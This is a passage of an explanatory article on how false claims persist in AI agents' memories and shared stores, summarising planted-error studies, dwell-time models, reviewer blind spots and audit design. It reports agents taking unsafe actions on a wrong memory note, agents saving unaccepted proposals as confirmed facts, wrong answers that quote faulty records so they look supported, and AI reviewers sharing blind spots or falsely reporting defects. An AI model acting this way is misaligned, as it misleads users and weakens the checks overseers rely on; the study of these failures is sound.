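In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with photos and text from a benchmark called Mem-Gallery. They first examined natural failures, using a memory system that ran on a small 4-billion-parameter model and answered 467 of 1,711 questions incorrectly. They replaced the output of one step at a time with a correct version, which let them trace 394 of these failures to the step where each began. Of those, 34% began in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating. In the other 38%, the model had the right evidence but answered incorrectly.

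They then planted errors in a memory run by a 30-billion-parameter model. Distortions replaced a true value with a plausible false one, and omissions removed the value. In one omission, "20–40%" became "a significant amount" in a record of how much a well-placed warehouse can cut lead time. The researchers accepted an edit only if the edited records no longer gave the right answer to the question it targeted but could still be used to answer other questions about the same part of the conversation.

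Rerunning a conversation with an edited memory can change later answers even if every fact stays the same, because the model's output varies with small changes in its input. Each planted error was therefore paired with a control edit that changed no facts, usually one that reversed the order of the sentences in the same records. The error's effect is the difference between the run with the error and the run with the control edit.

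The researchers followed an error by marking the edited record and every record the system later merged it into. Security engineers use the same method, called taint tracking, to trace untrusted data through a program. A merge might have restored the true fact, so the researchers also checked whether the error remained by asking the model to answer the question from the marked records alone.

| | Omissions | Distortions |
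|---|---|---|
| Errors planted | 130 | 133 |
| Error still in memory at the end of the conversation | 65% | 80% |
| Marked record among those retrieved for the question | 85% | 100% |
| Wrong answers after the planted error | 28% | 45% |
| Wrong answers after the control edit | 3% | 2% |
| Share of the wrong answers that quoted a marked record | 62% | 97% |

The survival figures of 65% and 80% combine errors of different ages. The edits came at different points in the conversations, and the researchers checked them all at the end, so some errors had much less time to disappear than others.

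As the last row shows, when a distortion led to a wrong answer, the answer nearly always quoted the faulty record, so it looked well supported. A reviewer who checked only that the quotation matched the record would have approved it.

Distorting a fact did much less damage when other records or photos also contained it. Distortions raised the share of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when there was no other evidence and by 10 points when there was. For omissions, the increases were 59 and 5 points. But the researchers planted one error at a time, so the other evidence was normally correct. If an agent has copied a false claim into several notes, the extra notes support the error instead.

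The researchers also checked whether the planted errors had caused the wrong answers. Across the error types, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the control edit, and the remaining 3 stayed wrong for no clear reason.

### Systems that repair their own memory

MemDoctor is also the name of a repair method that Jiang and colleagues built on this analysis. After answering a question, the model that maintains the memory works backward:

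1. It lists up to four facts that the question requires and looks for them in the retrieved records. If they are all there but point to a different answer, it answers again.
2. It searches lower-ranked records for any missing facts. If it finds them there, retrieval failed, and it searches again with a new query.
3. It looks in earlier versions of the records. A fact that appears only in an old version was lost in an update, so the model restores it.
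4. If no version has the fact, or every version states it incorrectly, it rewrites the record from the original conversation.

The method accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory. It runs for up to three rounds without information about whether the answer was right.

The method raised accuracy on Mem-Gallery from 72.7% to 75.6%. It corrected 94 of the 467 wrong answers but made 44 of the 1,244 right answers wrong. On a second benchmark, MemLens, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.4%. Adding the method to two existing systems, MuRAG and A-Mem, improved each by about 1.5 points on Mem-Gallery. On MemLens, MuRAG improved by 7.7 points and A-Mem by 4.1.

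Working through the steps separately seems to help. In an early version, the model read the whole history at once and identified one step as faulty. It chose the answering step in 74% of cases, and its repairs worked no better than answering again.

The method is weakest on confidently stated false claims. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of the planted distortions, because a wrong value that appears consistently in memory passes any check against memory. In a test on 247 planted failures, the researchers told the model when its answers were wrong and allowed five rounds. It then found the faulty step in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%. In normal use, evidence that an answer is wrong has to come from outside the memory, such as from a user's complaint or a test call to the billing service.

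Jiang and colleagues discarded every repair before the next question, so their results can't show whether the method shortens dwell time. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether repairs last. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks and a memory with one wrong record, such as a note that a protected branch of a repository was unprotected. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model than those in the other two experiments.

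| Memory | Tasks completed correctly and safely | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the record prevented most of the unsafe actions but left the agent without information it needed. StateWise instead removes or changes records one at a time to see which affect the agent's plan. It then checks those records against the live system or asks the developer, and saves the correction. It also checks the new plan before the agent acts, which may be why it did better than an ordinary agent with a correct memory.

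Peng and colleagues then ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the memory between tasks. With StateWise, the agent completed 92.7% of the second, third and fourth tasks correctly, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record stayed in place. However, a simulated developer answered the questions, and a memory can be in use for far more than four tasks.

### When the old claim stays beside the new one

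Many memory systems save a new fact without removing the one it replaces. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. When a system stored every version and searched by similarity, an outdated version ranked first for 53% of the test questions.

A model may not use the current fact even when it is in the prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four statements, including the current fact, and told them that later statements overrode earlier ones. They then replaced an unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact. Accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 new mistakes repeated the outdated fact. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because many of the "outdated" facts were true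 in the real world and the "current" ones were invented, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*.

Dates can resolve much of the conflict between versions of a statement. In Murshed's test, showing the year of each statement raised accuracy from 55.8% to 95.9% for one model and from 61.1% to 95.7% for another, even though the store still held every version. This works only if the dates are reliable and the memory system passes them to the model.

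Murshed also tested several memory systems on 150 of the facts without showing dates. Where the table gives two figures for a system, each comes from a different model managing the memory.

| System | What happens to the old fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple store | It stays | 57.3% |
| Mem0, version 0.1.118 | A model decides whether to update it | 72.0% |
| Mem0, version 2.0.11 | It stays, because this version no longer makes that decision | 62.7% |
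| Graphiti, default search | The system marks it invalid, but the search ignores the mark | 59.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | The search respects the mark | 89.3% |
| LangMem | A model updates it in place | 83.3% or 61.3% |
| ERASE | A model edits or deletes it | 86.7% or 98.0% |

Graphiti usually marked outdated facts as outdated, but its default search still returned them as if they were current. In measurements of dwell time, such a mark should count as the end of a false claim only if readers see it or the search uses it. When ERASE used the weaker model, it had the opposite fault of deleting some true facts about unrelated subjects.

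A correction is also less effective if the agent has already copied the old claim. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), four memory systems retrieved an old claim six times, either only reading it or also saving a new version each time. The researchers then added a verified correction. Systems that had only read the claim never gave the old answer afterward, while those that had saved new versions gave it in 19.5% to 23.2% of cases.

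The old claim's prominence in search results hardly changed over the next 30 queries. Those queries couldn't write to memory, though, so nothing could have removed the copies. The result shows that further searches alone don't reduce the copies' influence, but not how long the copies would last in normal use.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping records from the same source, allowing each group only one place in the results, and excluding groups that a verified correction had replaced. With one of the models they tested, this and a final check of the answer cut the share of outdated answers from 10.6% to 2.8%. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, the same method lowered accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it withheld old information with nothing to replace it.

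### Benchmarks that test for outdated memories

Scores on these benchmarks depend heavily on whether the change is stated openly. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench. One of its tests uses numbered statements, where a later statement replaces any earlier one it contradicts. On one part of this test, *TEPA* (2026) reports 89.0% for a system that replaces the old value and 58.3% for one that only adds the new value. A simple rule that keeps the latest value also scored 89.0%. *StateFuse* (2026) reports that four different memory designs each scored 97.5% on 282 questions from the benchmark.

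Changes that the user only implies are much harder to catch. The benchmark by Chao and colleagues, described earlier, includes three kinds of questions about each change. The next table gives the scores for cases where one change makes a memory about something else false, as when a broken leg rules out cycling to work. It compares the best ordinary model in the study with CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype, which reviews related memories whenever new information arrives.

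| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 69% | 89% |
| Can you plan maintenance for the user's daily rides? | 14% | 75% |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 55% | 43% |

Gemini often identified the change when asked about it, but when a question was worded as if nothing had changed, it answered on that basis. CUPMEM made this mistake much less often. It scored 68.0% on the whole benchmark using GPT-4o-mini, which scored only 8.7% by itself. Most existing memory systems that the researchers tested with the same model scored below 10%.

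When new evidence arrived, LightMem, one of those systems, found the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases but classified only 3.3% of the memories it found as needing an update. In most of the failures at this step, therefore, LightMem had found the outdated memory but did not classify it as outdated.

Scores have since improved. *TRACE* (2026), which tests a method for tracking whether memories are still valid, reports scores of 91% and 90% on two of three groups of these harder cases with a Gemini model, compared with 78% and 70% for a static method.

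These benchmarks measure whether an agent notices an outdated memory during a test. A high score should mean a shorter detection lag, but it doesn't show that the agent repairs the memory.

### Running the same test on a deployed agent

Xiao and colleagues tested small models in conversations of only 15 turns. Counting in turns also makes the results hard to translate into dwell time. Twelve turns might take ten minutes in a chat, or a year for an agent that handles billing once a month. A test on a deployed agent can use the real model and record dates instead of turns.

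Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, provide a useful model for longer tests. They ran simulated agents for 50 to 200 sessions and questioned them at set points without letting the questions change the memory. They scored the answers with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. One measure is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives an old value.

A test that combines their approach with the planting experiments could work as follows:

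1. Copy the agent's memory and the systems it works with, so that planted errors can't harm anyone.
2. Choose false claims that resemble the agent's real mistakes, including some that people have corrected before.
3. Put each claim in something the agent reads, and let its memory system decide whether to save it.
4. Run the same tasks on a clean copy, a copy with the error in memory, a copy with it in the conversation, and a copy with both. Add a copy with a harmless edit as a control.
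5. On days 1, 7, 30 and 90, duplicate each memory, search the duplicate for the claim, ask a direct question about it, and then discard the duplicate.
6. At a random time, repair the memory, the conversation, both or neither, and continue watching for recurrence.

For step 2, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established (2026)* suggests a realistic type of error. When the agents in that study stored a proposal the user had never accepted, they recorded it as a confirmed fact in 86% to 100% of cases. A researcher could plant a suggestion to change the billing service's time unit and see whether the agent later treats the change as made.

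Step 3 avoids a bias in Xiao and colleagues' design. They excluded conversations in which the error never reached the memory, so their curve covers only stored errors. If all 19 of Qwen's excluded conversations were of this kind, the curve for every attempted error would start at 87% instead of 100%. A filter that blocked most false claims before storage would make no difference to a curve that starts at 100%. A deployed test should therefore report both the share of errors that the agent stores and how long those errors survive.

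Step 5 duplicates the memory because asking the agent a question can change the memory being measured. An agent that answers "the billing API returns seconds" might save that answer as a new note, or the question might prompt it to check and correct the claim. The scoring also needs a rule for answers that mention an old value without relying on it. *PACMI* (2026) counts an outdated memory as reused only if the answer treats it as current, not if the answer rejects it or refers to it as history.

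Zhu and colleagues' method can help locate the cause of a wrong answer. The researcher first replaces the agent's search with one that always finds the relevant notes. If this corrects the answer, the search was at fault. If not, the researcher gives the agent the original evidence instead of its notes. If the answer is then right, the notes were faulty; if it is still wrong, the model can't use the evidence properly.

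Even after a complete repair of its memory, an agent may rebuild an error from its own earlier behavior. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) examines this risk. Monitoring should therefore continue after the repair, and the log should include the agent's past work as well as its notes.

Spreading the errors over many copies of the memory is better than planting a hundred in one, where finding one error can expose the rest, as probably happened to Halavais on Wikipedia. Each copy also has to run long enough for the agent to need the claim several times. For a monthly job, that means months of real time or a simulated clock. Any automatic deletion must follow the simulated clock too, or a rule that deletes notes unused for 28 days will never take effect during the test.

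## Finding out why an error lasts

A false claim usually leaves a store because someone or something examines it, notices the error and fixes it for good. An error can last because any one of these steps fails, and writing the hazard as a product helps to find which:

hazard per day = inspections per day × chance that an inspection notices the error × chance that noticing leads to a lasting fix

An inspection is any event that could expose the error, such as a person reading the claim, an agent using it or a program testing it. Suppose people read a page 10 times a day, they notice the error in 1% of readings, and 20% of those detections lead to a fix. The hazard is 10 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.02 per day. If it stays constant, the mean dwell time is 1 / 0.02 = 50 days. With one reading a month instead of 10 a day, the mean is about 41 years.

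Readers notice the error 0.1 times per day on average, so the mean detection lag is 10 days. Four out of five readers who notice it change nothing, which adds a mean repair lag of 40 days. If every reader who noticed the error fixed it, the mean dwell time would fall to 10 days, but no lower.

This model is only an illustration, and it assumes that every inspection has the same, independent chance of success. Real stores break that assumption in at least three ways:

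- Some errors are harder to notice than others. If readers notice half of the errors 1.9% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, the average is still 1%, but the mean dwell time is 263 days instead of 50.
- Ten sessions of one agent tend to judge a note the same way, so ten readings may be worth little more than one.
- The factors can affect each other. On a busy page, each reader may assume that somebody else will report the error.

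For a particular error, the store's records usually show which factor to suspect.

| Factor | How to measure it | Sign that it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Count the readings, tests and scheduled checks that involved the claim | There were few or none |
| Noticing | Plant similar errors and count how many inspections catch them | Many inspections but no reports |
| Lasting fix | Follow each report to its outcome | Reports exist, but the error stayed or came back |

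The outdated SpaceX claim on Grokipedia belongs in the last row, because readers reported it within a day and Grok had stopped processing reports. The billing note belongs mainly in the first row, because the agent needs it only once a month.

### How hard a claim is to check

An agent may read a claim without checking it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two AI reviewers, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors that the researchers had inserted. Both caught only a small fraction when simply asked for a review. Adding a sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they caught. These models are now old, but the result shows how much the chance of noticing an error can depend on the reader's instructions.

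Checking also costs more than writing. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) requested 5,880 misleading news articles from seven AI models and gave the results to a fact-checking agent that could search the web. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article, mostly because writing costs differed, while checking costs stayed between 15 and 22 cents. At the average ratio, an owner who spent as much on checking as on writing could check about one article in twelve.

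Articles that appeared to have more credible sources named more real people and organizations, but their claims were hardly better supported. Confirming that a cited agency exists is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

Spot checks can also fail. Some of the articles were real news reports that a model had altered, and in one group 82.7% of the claims were still supported. Someone who picked three claims at random from such an article would find all three supported about 57% of the time.

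Huang and colleagues also had an AI judge estimate, from the text alone, how much work each article would take to verify. When the estimate was higher, the fact-checking agent more often found too little evidence to decide. A reviewer who can't settle a claim will often leave it in place. The articles were deliberate falsehoods about public affairs, though, and many claims in a codebase take far less work to check, such as the billing note, which needs one test call.

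Some kinds of error are also harder to find than others. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, a new session of Claude Opus 4.6 checked code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained planted errors. It found 48% of factual errors and 37% of internal contradictions, but only 19% of cases where a necessary function was missing. Omissions are easy to miss because a reader sees only what is on the page.

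Errors are also hard to notice when the evidence is somewhere other than the error itself. *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025) tested AI judges on 100 faulty programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. The judges repeatedly missed some errors that required following the program's state from one place to another, such as using a file before opening it.

### Whether anything breaks

People look for a cause when they see a failure, but a false claim may not produce a visible one. In an experiment in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, an agent attempted 30 tasks with correct procedures in its memory, with incorrect ones, and with none. It completed 40% of the tasks with correct procedures, 20% with incorrect ones, and 23% with none. The last two results differ by a single task, so an owner who compared the agent's results before and after it learned a wrong procedure might see no change. Most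 of the harm was in missing the improvement that a correct procedure would have brought.

Even a clear failure may not reveal which claim caused it. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a shopping agent that kept clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". Its success rate rose when they deleted one rule from its memory. Someone who saw only the failed purchases could easily have blamed the model instead of the rule.

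Capable agents can hide errors by working around them, as they did with the outdated test command in Mehtiyev and colleagues' experiments. When the task succeeds anyway, nobody has a reason to look at the instruction file. More capable agents may therefore make some false claims last longer while making them less harmful.

### Who can fix an error, and who does

A person or agent who notices an error can get it fixed only if they can edit the store or reach someone who can. Grokipedia's readers could do neither once Grok stopped, whereas GitHub's Copilot agents can save a corrected fact themselves.

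An error can last even when anyone is allowed to fix it, if everyone expects someone else to act. In July 2008, a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". He had invented the name as a joke and could have removed it at any time. According to a New Yorker article quoted in bram.us' *How a Racoon became an Aardvark* (2014), he assumed that someone would notice the missing citation and flag the edit. He then forgot about it, and the name stayed for almost six years.

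Maintainers are also more likely to act on a report that gives them a clear basis for judging it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites a company trial in which AI reviewers compared code with human-written specifications. Developers adopted 90.9% more of these reviewers' suggestions than of an ordinary AI reviewer's. In the example above, the same relative increase would raise the chance of a fix from 20% to 38% and cut the mean dwell time from 50 days to 26. This only indicates the possible size of the effect, because adopting a code suggestion differs from correcting a false claim.

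Maintainers who receive many false alarms may stop reading the reports. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, about 70% of an average review's findings matched no planted error, although some may have been real defects that were already there. In 136 cases, a reviewer from another company seems to have wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist, perhaps because its training data didn't cover that feature or tool. A maintainer who trusted such a report would replace a true claim with a false one.

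### How a corrected error comes back

If half of all fixes don't last, the chance of a lasting fix in the example falls from 20% to 10%. The claim is then false for an average of 100 days in total, even though each false period still averages 50 days.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* describes one way for this to happen, which it calls error reproduction:

1. An agent saves a false rule.
2. It follows the rule in later tasks, and its memory keeps records of what it did.
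3. A maintainer deletes the rule but not the records.
4. The agent summarizes the records and arrives at the same rule again.

After a developer deletes the billing note, for example, the memory may still hold records of several runs in which the agent multiplied billing times by 1,000. An agent that summarizes those runs could reasonably conclude that the times need converting.

The researchers tested how much harm stored rules do. Their agents worked through ten rounds of 50 tasks in simulated homes, shops and science lessons, then attempted separate test tasks. In one comparison, the agents either saved the guidance they derived from past records or discarded it after each task.

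| Model and tasks | Success with guidance discarded | Success with guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the guidance lowered success in all four comparisons, but reusing bad rules directly would also lower success, even if they never led to new bad rules. To look for such reproduction, the researchers flagged a rule as associated with failure if success was at least 5 percentage points lower on test tasks where the agent had retrieved it than on the others. They then traced each new rule to the older rules the agent had been using when it produced the records from which the new rule was derived. In most of six settings, new rules that traced back to a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged than other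 new rules, by up to 55 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that errors reproduce. A flag may only mean that the agent used a rule on difficult tasks, and related rules tend to apply to the same tasks. The researchers also didn't report how many rules were in each group. A stronger test would be to plant a false rule, let the agent use it, delete it, and see whether that agent then writes the rule more often than an agent that never had it.

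Such a test could measure how often the agent summarizes records made under the false rule, how often the summary repeats the rule, and how often the memory saves the result. If these chances were 30%, 40% and 90% for each daily summary, the rule would have about an 11% chance of returning each day. It would return after about nine days on average, compared with the 50 days it took to remove.

### Damage from repeated updating

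*Memory Is a Derivation* found that repeated rewriting can distort notes, and Zhang and colleagues traced how the damage builds up. They began with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then built a memory of lessons from the same puzzles, with the correct solutions available. Its accuracy fell to about 54% within ten rounds when it updated the memory after each puzzle, but stayed at 100% when it drew its lessons from all the puzzles at once. The repeated small updates therefore caused the drop, not the evidence.

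The drop also appeared in a larger test of ten runs on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the model could solve without memory, which favors the 58.5% figure but doesn't bias the comparison between one round and ten.

To find out which part of updating caused the damage, the researchers limited what the model could do with its old notes while it wrote new ones.

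| What the model could do with old notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See, edit and delete them | 43.2% |
| See them only | 50.0% |
| See and delete them, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Nothing, because they were hidden | 70.0% |
| No notes, only the original records | 76.6% |

Taking away the model's ability to edit notes, while still letting it delete them, raised accuracy by about 21 points. Hiding the old notes from a model that could only add new ones raised it by 20. So rewriting old notes lowered accuracy roughly as much as letting them influence new ones.

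Stronger models don't avoid the problem. The researchers also let four models manage their own memories through a coding agent.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The peak score is partly luck because it is the best of many, so the fall from it overstates the decline. By the end, two models scored lower than they did without memory, one scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher.

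These scores measure usefulness, not the number of false claims, but one of the causes that Zhang and colleagues identified does create false claims. When a model condenses a lesson, it may drop the conditions under which the lesson holds. This could undo a correction. For example, a developer might replace the billing note with "The billing API returned seconds until the fix on day 40", and a later summary might shorten that to "The billing API returns seconds".

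### When a copy becomes the source

The name "Brazilian aardvark" lasted partly because other publications repeated it. About a year after his edit, Breves found the name on hundreds of websites. British newspapers used it in 2010, and it later appeared in books from two university presses. Wikipedia's article eventually cited one of the newspaper reports as evidence for the name. Editors removed the name in May 2014, after the New Yorker article explained where it had come from.

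This is circular sourcing, in which a claim's seemingly independent support derives from the claim itself. In July 2008, a careful reader could have searched for the name and found nothing, but by 2011 the same search would have returned articles in national newspapers. The chance of noticing this one error therefore fell as it aged, whereas earlier sections explained falling hazards by the early removal of easy errors.

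To test for circular sourcing, a researcher can ignore any source published after the claim first entered the store, unless that source shows where it got the information. For example, no online use of "Brazilian aardvark" predates Breves's edit.

An agent's stores can produce the same loop without an outside publisher. If an agent doubts the billing note and checks it against AGENTS.md, the two will agree, because another agent copied the line from the note. Without a record of where each claim came from, their agreement looks like confirmation.

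### Whether a reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

A writer and a reviewer built on the same model may share blind spots, as AI auditors probably do. *When Does a Second Model Help?* compared reviewers on 30 texts and programs that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and then seeded with 150 errors. Two reviews by Claude, each in a new session, together found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

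This doesn't prove that Claude was blind to its own errors, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because it partly relied on matching Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 reviews in Claude's first run were in English.

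Using a second company's model didn't make the reviews independent, either. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were unrelated, they would have shared about 54, but they shared 65. Some errors are probably hard for any current model.

A second review in the same session had a lower F1 score (21.7%) than a single review in a new session (28.6%).

Planted errors may understate the problem, because a model that inserts an error on purpose could presumably have given the right answer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes that models made unintentionally on 116 programming problems. A reviewer read each program without running it and could submit a revised version.

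| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs | Fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 5 |

Codex fixed almost two-thirds of its own failures, so models can catch some of their own mistakes. Claude fixed few of its own, but Codex did no better on them and broke 13 working programs. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude checks its work more thoroughly while writing, which leaves mostly difficult errors for any reviewer. Only 10 programs failed, too few to distinguish that explanation from a shared blind spot.

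AI-written tests can have the same weakness as AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes a 2025 study in which the mistakes of AI-written tests clustered, while people's mistakes were more varied. The tests tended to repeat the errors of the model that wrote them.

If a reviewer cannot notice a particular error, its inspections will never lead to the error's removal, however often it looks. An owner can test for this by planting mistakes the writer has made before, which users or failed runs exposed, and running the reviewer several times. Errors it misses every time need a different kind of check, such as a test call or a review by a person who knows the subject.

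## Choosing and testing ways to shorten dwell time

The owner of a store can take measures against false claims before they enter it, while it holds them, when an agent reads them, or after someone has corrected them. Most published tests of these measures report how accurate the agent or the store became, not how long errors lasted, and the two don't always improve together.

### Filtering what an agent saves

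*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on three agents that save records of past tasks and use them as examples when they face similar ones. One agent answers questions about patient records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on networked devices. Each began with 100 or 180 saved records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

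| What the agent saved | Success on patient records | Success on driving | Success on network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last row represents a human reviewer who never makes a mistake, so it is a best case. Two of the agents did clearly worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, because they imitated mistakes from similar tasks and then saved the results. The researchers confirmed this by rerunning the driving agent with the correct path in every saved record. The agent fell further and further behind this error-free version when it saved everything or relied on the language model's approval.

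A filter reduces the number of errors that enter a store, but it can raise their mean dwell time if it mostly blocks short-lived ones. Suppose 100 errors enter each month. Half are obvious and last 2 days, and half are obscure and last 60, so the mean is 31 days. A filter that blocks 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the obscure ones lets in 5 obvious errors and 45 obscure ones, which raises the mean to about 54 days. The filter still helps, because it cuts the total time errors spend in the store from 3,100 error-days to 2,710. Error-days are therefore a better measure of a filter than mean dwell time.

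Xiong and colleagues also tested deleting records that had led to poor results. Once an agent has used a record a minimum number of times, the system averages the scores of those tasks and deletes the record if the average is too low. When tasks were scored against known answers, deletion raised the success rate by 3.8, 0.9 and 4.3 percentage points for the three agents. When a language model scored the tasks, the success rate rose by 0.7 points for the first agent but fell by 3.0 and 7.6 points for the others, because scoring errors sometimes led the system to delete good records.

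Track records are also slow to show that a once-true claim has become false. If a note helped with its first 20 tasks and then became false, its success rate would fall to 50% only after 20 failures. For a monthly job like the billing run, that would take 20 months. Averaging only the last few uses would reveal the change sooner.

A simpler rule deleted records that the agent had seldom used recently. With known answers as the filter, it shrank the memories by 60% to 83% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points. But the rule would delete a rarely used record whether or not the record was true.

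### Proposing changes claim by claim

Martin and Van Durme's document-updating system finds claims missing from an article, assigns each one to a section, and rewrites only the sections that gain a claim. A reviewer can see the proposed claims beside the changed text and approve or reject each one.

The researchers used the system to add facts from other language editions to English Wikipedia articles, and compared it with two simpler methods.

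| What the model received | Source claims it added | Original claims it kept | Claims in the result with support in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sources' full text | 71.6% | 94.6% | 83.7% |
| Every claim from the sources | 78.6% | 94.3% | 85.3% |
| Only new claims that conflicted with nothing | 89.1% | 95.0% | 87.8% |

Filtering the claims first worked best on every measure, but about 5% of the original claims still disappeared, and 12% of the claims in the result had no support in the documents.

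When a new claim contradicts the article, the system flags the conflict and leaves the article unchanged. This stops a bad source from overwriting a true claim. But if the article is wrong, its false claim stays until someone resolves the conflict. The method could therefore shorten detection lag, but it could shorten repair lag only if someone reviewed the flags, which nobody did in these experiments.

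### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Writing a claim as a test lets a program check it repeatedly. A daily test call to the billing service would have failed within a day of the fix on day 40, cutting the detection lag from 30 days to at most one.

A proof can cover every input within stated limits, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, work that used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points that developers use for testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on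 inputs under 64 MB in a model of a particular processor and operating system.

Rerunning proofs after every change shows immediately when a change breaks a proven property, but errors outside that property can last as long as before. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a proof verifies only its own model and specification, and that deciding what to prove is now the hard part. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over ten years, bugs kept appearing in the unverified code around verified components. Both papers come from companies that do verification work, which have little reason to exaggerate its limits.

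In the billing example, a proof could show that the agent's code multiplies every time value by 1,000. The proof would still be valid after day 40, when the code would be wrong, because the change happened in a service that the proof doesn't cover.

### How often to audit, and what an audit misses

An audit checks the claims in a store on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. Suppose it runs every T days and catches a share p of the false claims each time, and that maintainers fix whatever it catches on the same day. An error arises, on average, halfway between two audits, so it waits T/2 days for the first. It then survives an average of 1/p − 1 audits before one catches it, and each of those adds T days:

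mean dwell time = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

An audit that runs every 30 days and catches 60% of false claims gives a mean dwell time of 30 × (1/0.6 − 1/2) = 35 days. Running it every 15 days would halve the mean to 17.5 days. Raising the catch rate to 90% instead would reduce it to about 18 days.

The formula assumes that each audit has a 60% chance of catching an error, even one that earlier audits missed. If the auditor shares the writer's blind spots and so always misses the same 40% of errors, those errors will remain no matter how often the audit runs.

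| Age of the error | Still standing if misses are independent | Still standing if the same 40% always escape |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40% | 40% |
| 60 days | 16% | 40% |
| 90 days | 6% | 40% |

The median dwell time is 25 days in both cases, so an owner can't use it to tell which kind of audit they have. They need to follow planted errors through at least two audits, preferably more.

### False alarms and automatic edits

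Audits also flag true claims. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 claims in a store are false, and an audit flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. It flags 160 false claims and 490 true ones, so only about 25% of its 650 flags are correct.

If an agent automatically edited every flagged claim, it could fix 160 errors and create 490, leaving the store with 530 false claims instead of 200. If every right flag leads to a good correction and every wrong flag makes a true claim false, automatic edits reduce the number of false claims only when more than half of the flags are right. To meet that condition in this store, the audit would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.6% of true claims.

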